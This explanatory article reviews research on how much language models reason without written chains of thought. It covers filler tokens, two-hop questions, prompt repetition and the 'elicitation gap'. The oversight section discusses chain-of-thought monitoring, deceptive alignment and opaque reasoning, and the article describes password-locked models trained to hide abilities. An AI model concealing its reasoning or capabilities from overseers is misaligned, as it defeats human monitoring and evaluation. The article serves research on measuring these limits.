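# How far prompting understates what language models can work out without written reasoning

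## What is single-pass reasoning, and what is an elicitation gap?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a hard question, it can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT), or it can answer immediately. Single-pass reasoning is any reasoning the model does within its activations, the numbers it computes internally, without generating tokens that carry intermediate results. Much of the literature calls this latent or implicit reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason over several steps, distinguishes "implicit" reasoning in hidden activations from "explicit" reasoning in written text.

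A model's single-pass reasoning is hard to measure because the score depends on how the model is tested. Solved examples before the question, different wording or some further training may all raise it. Elicitation means using methods like these to get a model to show an ability it already has. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best score such methods have reached and the score under a plain prompt.

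### How a transformer produces one token

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The model first turns the token at each position in its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

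Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions by reading from the vectors of some tokens and writing into the vector of another. The MLP works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything added by earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers communicate only through it. For example, if layer 10 works out that a phrase refers to John Lennon, it adds that result to the stream, and layer 30 can use it unless a layer in between deletes it.

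After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to predict the next token. One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass. In models of this type, attention lets a position draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

### Why writing a step down adds steps

We can picture the computation as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Within a pass, information can move straight up or up and to the right, but it cannot move down. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information therefore travels at most L steps in a network with L layers. A longer prompt makes the grid wider, which allows more work to happen in parallel, but does not make it taller.

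Generating a token changes this. A result that so far exists only in the upper layers becomes text, which enters the next pass at the bottom, so all the layers can work on it again. According to Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer. Each intermediate token can serve as a memory that one step leaves for the next, which *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) calls "a kind of recurrent state".

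One of He and colleagues' test tasks, finding the net result of a long list of rearrangements of five objects, shows the advantage of written steps. A model that writes the current arrangement after each item on the list has only one small update to make per item, while a model that must answer at once has to process the entire list in a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that a transformer of constant depth, given T written steps, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. Without written steps, the same kind of transformer is limited to a much narrower class of highly parallel problems. The proof shows what some setting of the weights could do, but not whether training finds that setting.

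### Immediate answers, filler tokens and written reasoning

Experimenters question models under different conditions, and conflating these conditions causes much confusion. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, distinguish an immediate answer, an answer after filler tokens, and an answer after a chain of thought. Filler tokens are content-free tokens placed between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100. Written reasoning gives a model both extra positions to compute at and intermediate results to read back. The filler test is meant to separate the two by providing only the positions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of the test, in which experimenters replaced the model's written reasoning with strings of "..." tokens of varying length.

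In the grid picture, filler adds columns but does not make the grid taller. The network can do useful work in the columns above the dots, and the answer position can attend to that work, but the dots carry none of it back to the bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues therefore argue that filler may help with problems that split into parallel parts but cannot provide the serial computation of a real chain of thought.

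An immediate answer is single-pass reasoning in the strict sense. An answer after filler counts only in a looser sense: no token states an intermediate result, yet the model has had more positions to work with than the question alone provides. Both are no-CoT answers. An answer after written reasoning is neither, even when the reasoning is short or badly expressed. (An answer that is several tokens long strictly takes several passes, one for each token. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, sidestep the complication by choosing names of people and cities that are single tokens for one of their models.)

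Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined how the conditions differ inside the open-weights model DeepSeek V3. They gave it small systems of equations, such as ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The intermediate values here are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. The researchers read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which treats a layer's state as if it were the final one and shows which tokens it favours, and averaged the results over 500 examples in each condition. With no filler, the quantities appeared one after another at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same order of depth but spread across the dots' positions. With written reasoning, each quantity appeared just before the place where the model wrote it down. On this task, filler computation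 therefore looks like an ordinary single pass with more positions to compute in, and not much like a silent derivation. Filler can still improve accuracy, and Brauer and colleagues found that it raised DeepSeek V3's score from 54% to about 72% on questions that add a number to one remembered fact.

A tester also has to make sure that the model writes no reasoning before a no-CoT answer. Balesni and colleagues instruct the model to answer directly, with no other text before or after. An instruction may not be enough for a model trained to reason at length before answering, and for one such model, Kimi K2.5, Brauer and colleagues pre-filled an empty reasoning block so that the answer had to come next.

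### Two-hop questions

Much of the research on unwritten reasoning uses questions whose answer requires two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Completing it requires knowing that John Lennon performed *Imagine* and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated link between the song and the answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such a question as one relation applied to the result of another, here spouse(performer(*Imagine*)). They call it a two-hop prompt, in contrast to the one-hop prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is", which has the same answer but requires only one fact.

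The question is easy with written reasoning. The model writes that the performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon, and then faces a one-hop question about a name already in the text. When the model answers immediately, it never writes the name, so the network has to identify Lennon in some layer and look up his spouse in a later one. Balesni and colleagues explain that this works only if the layers that hold the fact about the marriage come after the layers that identify the singer, because otherwise the name is available too late for the pass to use it. Biran and colleagues find this order in the models they examined, with the bridge entity emerging in early layers and the final answer in later ones.

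Such questions are useful to researchers because each part can be checked separately. If a model completes "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly but fails on the combination, missing knowledge cannot be the reason. Biran and colleagues collected between 202 and 595 failures of this kind for each of six open models. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may associate the song directly with Yoko Ono and answer without first identifying Lennon.

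### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

If a model fails the *Imagine* question under one prompt but passes it under another, it helps to distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction, which it calls informal. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt. Whether a model exhibits a capability can depend on things that have little to do with the task. For example, the paper cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

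Without the word "reasonable", any model able to copy text would count as having nearly every capability, since the prompt could always include the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues require that the prompt not itself effectively provide the capability in question. In their example, translating single words from French to English, the prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not contain a French–English dictionary.

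The condition applies fairly directly to two-hop questions. Solved examples about other songs and singers show the model what sort of answer to give, but it still has to find Lennon itself. A prompt that adds "John Lennon performed *Imagine*" does the first hop for the model. If the test is of reasoning without written steps, the prompt also can't invite the model to think step by step. That would be reasonable in some other tests, but here it would measure a different ability. Filler tokens are one borderline case, so a tester needs to say whether they mean single-pass reasoning in the strict or the loose sense.

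Greenblatt and colleagues restrict their definition to prompts, and they say that it leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, could easily bring out. Their experiments test how well fine-tuning recovers an ability that they had trained models to hide unless the prompt contained a password. Results are harder to interpret for models that weren't trained to hide an ability, because fine-tuning changes the model and a high score afterwards may reflect something it has only just learned.

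### Measuring the gap

The elicitation gap puts a number on the distance between what a model exhibits by default and the most that anyone has got it to exhibit:

elicitation gap = best elicited score − plain-prompt score

Both scores must concern the same ability. Suppose that a tester gives one model 200 two-hop questions, with the following (invented) results.

| Condition | Correct out of 200 | Score |
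|---|---|---|
| Plain question, immediate answer | 60 | 30% |
| Question stated twice, immediate answer | 76 | 38% |
| Five solved examples, immediate answer | 84 | 42% |
| Five solved examples, 100 dots before the answer | 96 | 48% |
| Written reasoning | 180 | 90% |

For no-CoT answers in general, the gap is 48 − 30 = 18 percentage points. In the strict sense, which excludes the dots, it is 42 − 30 = 12 points. The distance between the 90% and the other scores indicates how much writing helps, and is not part of either gap. The two are easy to confuse because each compares a low score with a higher one.

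Suppose a colleague then finds a better set of solved examples that raises the score with dots to 104 correct, or 52%. The gap grows to 22 points even though the model is the same. The methods tried are only some of the admissible methods, known and unknown, so their best result cannot exceed the best result overall. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and a measured gap is a lower bound on the full gap. A gap of zero would show only that the methods tried did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise conclude that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt that nobody has found might still bring it out. Measurements inside the network have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues looked for one narrowly defined pathway from the first hop to the second but expected the real computation to be more spread out, so they said that the effects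 they measured might understate the ability.

The bound holds only for real successes, since lucky guesses and shortcuts inflate a score without any reasoning. Picking the best of several methods also introduces luck. With 200 questions, a score of 48% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the highest of several scores is probably partly due to luck. Testers can correct for this by choosing the method on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The gap also depends on the starting prompt. A tester who begins with a clumsy plain prompt will report a larger gap than one who begins with a careful prompt, even if both end at 48%.

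### Why the gap matters for oversight

Developers and outside researchers hope to supervise AI systems partly by reading their chains of thought. How well that can work depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues argue that if models struggle with even simple two-hop inference when they cannot write, this is evidence that the complex reasoning needed for serious harm would also have to appear in text. One risk they consider is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want while pursuing its own aims. A model that had to write down its plans to deceive would be much easier to catch.

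Theory gives this hope some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain planning problems, and they suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one pass. But the argument concerns how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and it does not quantify how much planning a particular model could manage today. Forecasts of opaque reasoning, meaning reasoning that nobody can recover from a model's text, therefore have to start from measured no-CoT scores. An elicitation gap makes those scores too low, and so makes the forecasts too reassuring. Someone who took the 30% in the table as the model's ability would already be 18 points too low, and would carry that error into any estimate of what the model could plan unseen.

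## Why can a plain prompt understate what a model computes?

The 18-point gap in the invented table could have several causes. The model may have had trouble with the instructions, or given the right answer a high probability without ranking it first. It may do badly without the written explanation it normally produces. Or it may have identified the singer too late in the forward pass to look up his wife. These causes call for different remedies, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

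### Following the instructions as well as solving the problem

A prompt tests whether a model understands the test as well as whether it has the ability being measured. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, separated the two by measuring the same knowledge in two ways. To test whether a model knows that English verbs agree with their subjects, one can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. One can also quote those words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next, which Hu and Levy call a metalinguistic prompt. A model that handled the question perfectly would give identical probabilities both ways, so any drop in performance with the prompt must come from interpreting the question and reporting the answer.

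Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, using tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best score. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. In one exception, the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted final words best when the prompt was an instruction. None of the prompts contained solved examples, which Hu and Levy note might have improved the prompted scores. They conclude that failure under a metalinguistic prompt cannot establish that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

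The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy discuss, objects that a language model's failures directly reflect its competence. People can correct some of their mistakes when they have more time, so it makes sense to credit them with more competence than their performance shows. A language model, however, computes the same probabilities every time it receives the same text. Katzir's objection seems right about any single prompt, but it doesn't rule out an elicitation gap, which is a difference between prompts, because the probabilities change when the text changes.

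Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such difficulties affect weaker models more. They call these difficulties "task demands", a term from developmental psychology, where a young child may fail a test because she did not understand the question. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the models either wrote out an answer or chose between given answers to number patterns and trick questions. One such question asks for the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. The other comparison was again between direct probabilities and metalinguistic prompts.

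The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. This shrinkage was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046), and was not significant for the trick questions. In the Pythia family of models, the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training and found that the less demanding method revealed its abilities earlier.

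When a model chooses between answers instead of writing one, it can pick the right answer by guessing. A small model that cannot solve the trick questions would still score about 50% when choosing between two answers, but close to 0% when writing its own. Some of the measured gap between writing and choosing may therefore reflect guessing rather than hidden ability. Guessing is less of a concern in the comparison between direct probabilities and metalinguistic prompts, at least for word prediction, where the model does not choose between options.

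These experiments suggest which no-CoT tests will understate a model most, though none of them used two-hop questions. A chat prompt that asks a question, forbids explanation and prescribes an answer format demands more than "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which the model only has to continue. If the trend with size continues, a simple format should lower the scores of today's largest models only slightly, although Hu and Frank say they don't know whether the pattern holds over a wider range of sizes. If task demands lower small models' scores more than large models' scores, prompted scores will also exaggerate how fast ability grows with size.

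### What exact-match marking hides

Even if the model understands the prompt, the marking can hide part of what it has worked out. Exact-match marking gives a point only if the model's answer is the expected one. Suppose a model assigns probability to only three answers to the *Imagine* question and always gives the most probable one. The probabilities below are invented.

| Prompt | Yoko Ono (correct) | John Lennon | Linda McCartney | Answer given | Mark |
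|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | John Lennon | 0 |
| Two examples | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | John Lennon | 0 |
| Five examples | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yoko Ono | 1 |

The first two examples quadruple the probability of the correct answer, but the mark stays at 0. The next three don't change that probability but lower Lennon's, and the mark rises to 1. A tester who saw only the marks would credit the whole improvement to the last three examples.

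Real benchmarks behave in a similar way. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) showed this with five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the log of the correct answer's probability correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the computing power used in training. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the available options summed to 1, the share fell to about 40%, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Whether an answer is marked right depends on how the model spreads its remaining probability over the wrong options, which can change a great deal while the probability of the right one barely moves.

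Longer answers make the problem worse. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens completely right with probability

P(exact match) = p^L

If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a five-token answer entirely right with probability p⁵. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the exact-match score only from 3% to 17%, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score to 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this formula to explain "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the formula roughly matched GPT-3 models' arithmetic results. Under exact match, the ability to add two four-digit numbers seemed to appear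 abruptly. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs instead, performance improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance under exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact-match or multiple-choice marking.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models at different stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer, began to improve only when the models' error at predicting their training text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned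 addition from different random starting points. The models still fell into separate clusters when the researchers scored each answer by its worst-predicted token, a continuous counterpart to exact match. So although a low exact-match score sometimes hides steady progress, in other cases the model has made little progress.

A rise in the right answer's probability doesn't necessarily show two-hop reasoning. The probability of "Yoko Ono" might rise from 0.10 to 0.40 because the model has worked out who sang *Imagine*, or only because the examples taught it that the answer should be a woman's name. Exact match can also exaggerate an elicitation gap. If the right answer is only slightly less probable than the model's top answer on many questions, a prompt that adds a few hundredths to its probability could raise the score by a lot.

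### Models trained to explain first

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. In a no-CoT test, such a model must answer without that reasoning, and its training may not have made it reliable under those conditions. If so, its score would understate what it can do in a single pass.

This explanation is a conjecture. The closest support is from Hu and Frank, who judge task demands to be low when a test resembles what a model was trained to do. But all their models were base models, which had learned only to predict text, so their experiments didn't directly test a habit of explaining. Pan and colleagues review other indirect evidence. Some researchers have found attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, that pick up interim results from the text a model has already written. If a model that relies on such heads has to answer at once,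 there are no written interim results for them to pick up. This shows how written reasoning works, but it doesn't show that the model has an unused way of reaching the answer without it. Brauer and colleagues had to insert an empty reasoning block for Kimi K2.5, which is evidence that the habit exists, but not that breaking it lowers accuracy.

A low no-CoT score may instead be accurate, because a model that can always write its steps down may never have needed to learn to do them internally. To test whether habit or a lack of ability explains the score, one could train copies of one base model on the same problems, some to explain first and some to answer immediately, and then give all of them a few examples of immediate answers. If the copies trained to explain caught up with the others, habit would be the better explanation.

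### When the first fact arrives too late

The remaining cause is the order in which the network performs its computations. Biran and colleagues traced two-hop questions through six open models with between 32 and 80 layers. To find out what an internal state contains, they used Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to express the state in words. For the *Imagine* question, they would copy the state at the word "Imagine" from one layer into a different prompt, which lists names with short descriptions. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they would count Lennon as present in that layer.

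By this measure, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the first hop, here the word "Imagine", in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, it first appeared at layer 7.7 on average when the model answered correctly, and the final answer first appeared at the last word of the question at layer 16.9. In between, information about the bridge has to move from the first position to the second. To look for this movement, Biran and colleagues blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. They combined this test with two ways of reading the internal states and detected the movement in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

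Biran and colleagues suspect that when a model stores both facts but fails to combine them, its representation of Lennon forms too late for the layers that hold the fact about his marriage to use it. Results from Llama 3 8B give this some support, since the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in correct cases and at 11.9 in failures. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

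A more direct test is a procedure they call back-patching. It works as follows:

1. Run the question through the model and record the state at one position in a late layer.
2. Run the same question again, and replace the state at that position in an earlier layer with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the pass continue normally and read the answer.

Back-patching runs the early layers again on a result that they would otherwise never receive, without adding knowledge or changing weights. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly despite knowing both facts, it produced the right answer in 32% (LLaMA 2 13B) to 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of cases, depending on the model and the position patched. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, it did so in about 57%.

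These percentages show what back-patching could achieve if the best layers were always chosen. Biran and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Someone who did not already know the answer could not tell which pair to trust, and with so many attempts, some successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues therefore say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions.

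Whether the plain prompt understated these models at all is also debatable. The models had the facts and the mechanisms for looking them up, but the unmodified network could not use them in the necessary order. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if it succeeds under some reasonable prompt, so by their definition back-patching does not show that the model has the ability. The plain prompt more clearly understated the models in the 33% to 65% of failures where Patchscopes found the correct final answer at the last position. In those cases the network seems to have represented the answer and then produced something else. The true share may be lower, because one correct description among several attempts was enough to count.

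### Does the network really work in order?

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the view that models resolve hops in order through the layers. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. If each hop depends on the previous one, the first bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the final answer. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge at layer 5.6. Among questions where both could be found, the answer appeared strictly earlier in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases.

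One proposed explanation is probabilistic recall and extraction. The early layers recall many facts suggested by the wording of the question, possibly including the final answer, and attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant one. On this account, step-by-step order is just the most common pattern in simple questions. Back-patching, which inserts a state from a late layer into an early one, may help because it strengthens a weak memory of the answer, rather than because it gives the model more layers to use a bridge entity it found late.

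The evidence for the inversion is limited. On two-hop questions, both models show the ordinary order on average, as Liu and colleagues say. Even on four-hop questions, GPT-J's final answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average, after its first bridge entity at layer 5.4. Patchscopes is also unreliable in the earliest layers, where it sometimes produces common names, such as countries, that match an answer by chance. When Liu and colleagues tried to remove these errors by discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the original questions, the inversion in Llama 3 8B shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

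An answer that appears early may also have little effect on the model's final output. To test this, Liu and colleagues disrupted activity at different positions and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers reduced that probability more at the last few words than at the subject of the question. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, the drop was much smaller at the last words than at the subject. Early recall of the answer therefore seems to affect the weaker model's output more.

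Biran and colleagues' sequence still reasonably describes how models usually handle two-hop questions, though a sizeable minority of questions don't fit it. The cause of the failures is less settled. Liu and colleagues attribute them to weak recall in early layers and weak selection in later ones, while Biran and colleagues point to a shortage of layers after the first hop. The difference matters in practice because recall depends on the surrounding text, so a better prompt might strengthen it, but no prompt can add layers.

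### Which causes a better prompt can remove

Task demands are the easiest cause to reduce by prompting. A tester can phrase the question as a sentence to complete, or include solved examples that make the format obvious. Scoring answers by their probability needs no new prompt, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Without that access, a tester can still estimate an answer's probability by sampling the model's answers many times.

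If a model's habit of explaining does lower its no-CoT scores, examples of immediate answers in the prompt may be enough to overcome it. A strong habit might require fine-tuning, which gives results that are harder to interpret.

The problem is hardest to fix without changing the network when the model completes the first hop in too late a layer. Filler tokens add positions but no layers. The alternatives alter the network, for example by training the second fact into later layers. Pan and colleagues also describe editing the attention modules that use the intermediate result, and adding a mechanism that lets lower layers read what higher layers have computed at other positions. The added mechanism substantially improved accuracy on two-hop questions.

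## How much do examples, repetition and filler tokens raise no-CoT scores?

A tester can try to raise a no-CoT score without changing the model's weights by putting solved examples before the question, stating the question twice, or adding filler tokens after it. Examples give the model information about what the tester wants. Repeating the question adds no information but lets the model process it again, and filler tokens provide only extra positions for computation.

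### Solved examples

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, on puzzles made up almost entirely of examples. One prompt was "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The right continuation is Ottawa, because Oshawa is in Canada and Ottawa is its capital. This is a two-hop question with Canada as its bridge entity, and the prompt contains neither the country's name nor the word "capital". Other puzzles started from universities or landmarks, and some had a country's telephone code as the answer.

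Gemma needed more examples for these puzzles than for their one-hop counterparts, but it reached high accuracy with 20. A test with only as many examples as the one-hop puzzles require would have underestimated its ability.

It is less clear what the examples taught the model. An example can show the format of an answer (one name, no explanation) or the task (find the country, then its capital), and in these puzzles it has to show both. "Oshawa" alone is not a question, and a single example such as "Sydney, Canberra" is ambiguous because it could equally mean "another city in the same country". Some of the improvement between one example and 20 therefore probably comes from the model identifying the task. Examples have less to add to a prompt like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which already states the task in words. The puzzles also have no meaningful plain-prompt score to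 subtract, so their gains are not elicitation gaps in the usual sense.

The researchers also examined what changes inside the model and traced much of the first hop to a pair of attention heads in layer 24. They recorded the pair's output on a prompt about one country and inserted it while the model processed a prompt about another. In one version, the recorded prompt asked for a telephone code and the receiving prompt asked for a capital. The capital of the recorded prompt's country normally ranked in the hundreds or thousands among possible next tokens. After the insertion, it ranked in the top ten at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time. The heads therefore seem to represent the country itself, whatever the prompt asks about it.

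The more examples the prompt contained, the more the answer depended on these heads. This is evidence that examples do more than fix the format, because they also make the model rely more on identifying the country first. But the same pattern would appear if the examples only made the task clearer. One could separate the two explanations by stating the relation in words, as "the capital of the country that contains Oshawa", and then adding examples. If accuracy still rose as steeply, uncertainty about the task could not be the reason.

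The 2-billion-parameter model in the same family was much less accurate and had only a weaker, noisier version of the circuit. Examples seem to help most when the model already has a mechanism they can strengthen.

### Stating the prompt twice

Each token in a prompt can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when a list comes before a question, the model processes the list without any information about the question. If the prompt appears twice, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), using seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which they asked not to reason. They compared single and repeated prompts in 70 combinations of model and benchmark. Repetition was significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none.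 Their threshold for significance (p < 0.1) was lenient, but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many declines.

Repeating the prompt helps more when the order of its parts makes the task harder. In one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was given a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Repetition raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%, but Leviathan and colleagues designed this test to demonstrate the method, so the gain is far from typical. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after.

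When the models could reason step by step, the advantage of repeating the prompt nearly disappeared, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating the question. A model that has to answer immediately can't reread the question that way, but a second copy of the prompt lets it do so.

An earlier experiment, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating questions neither improved nor worsened answers on three question-answering datasets. Leviathan and colleagues point out that this experiment repeated only the question, which may explain the difference. When a passage comes before the question, the first copy of the question can already attend to the passage, so a second copy adds little. The model still processes the passage without access to the question. Repeating the whole prompt is therefore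 the better choice for a tester who wants the highest score.

Repetition fits the strict sense of single-pass reasoning fairly well, because the model generates no intermediate text and the second copy adds no information. The second copy does give the model more positions to compute at, as filler would. To check whether the extra positions alone explained the gains, Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with enough periods to keep the prompt the same length. The periods did not improve performance.

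### The first filler experiments

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reached the same result two years earlier. It tested a 175-billion-parameter dialogue assistant trained by Anthropic on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing the model's written reasoning with strings of dots. The strings ranged in length from zero to that of the longest chain of thought the model had produced in 100 attempts at the question. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark and fell slightly on some, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

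Most of these benchmarks left filler little room to help, because even real reasoning hardly improved the scores:

| Benchmark | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% |
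| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% |

Only the algebra problems gained more than five points from written reasoning. On a task where a full explanation adds two points, a row of dots could hardly add a measurable amount. The negative result therefore comes mainly from one benchmark and one model. The researchers nevertheless suggested that models in general do not use extra computation alone for helpful unstated reasoning.

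Later work showed that this conclusion was too broad. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers that could use filler on suitable tasks, so the architecture allows it. Brauer and colleagues also describe tests in which newer commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, benefited from filler without specific training to use it. On three-hop questions, counting to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

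### Gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in models with public weights, so they could examine the computation as well as the score. They mainly studied DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. Neither model had undergone reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought.

The models were asked four kinds of question. One-fact addition adds a given number to a remembered fact, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" (35 + 93 = 128). Two-fact addition adds two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Letter questions ask, for example, for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, so the model has to recall Chandigarh before it can answer "h". The fourth kind is a small system of equations. The prompt contains every number the model needs,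 but it also defines irrelevant variables, so the model has to keep track of which value belongs to which name.

Each prompt told the model to answer immediately and contained five solved examples. In the filler conditions, the examples contained filler too, and the prompt said how much of it to expect. The filler consisted of dots, a count (1 2 3 …) or the alphabet, or a scrambled version of the count or the alphabet. These are the scores without filler and with the best filler condition reported:

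| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Two-fact addition | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter questions | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| System of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% | 31% → 46% |

Kimi K2.5 is a later model that its developers did train to reason at length, and the researchers suppressed its written reasoning for this test. The equation scores for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are not directly comparable because the researchers gave Kimi K2 an easier set of problems.

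The baseline prompts also contained the five examples, so the gains come on top of whatever those examples contributed. The full gap between a bare question and the best prompt could therefore be larger than the table suggests. But the higher score in each pair is the best of several conditions, so luck may have raised it. This matters little for the equations, where every length of filler gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 a statistically significant gain.

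DeepSeek V3's three-point gain on two-fact addition is the net result of many changes in both directions. Brauer and colleagues stress that counting filler turned a wrong answer into a right one on 135 of the 1,500 test questions (9%), but the small net gain implies that about 80 to 90 other answers changed from right to wrong. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0005), though most of the changes cancelled out.

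Adding more filler helped up to a point, then the gain levelled off and eventually shrank when the filler was very long. On one-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 did best with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters. Filler placed before the question did not help. This is consistent with the model using the extra positions to work on the question, because positions before the question cannot attend to it. It is also evidence against the idea that filler merely signals that the question is hard or that the tester wants a careful answer.

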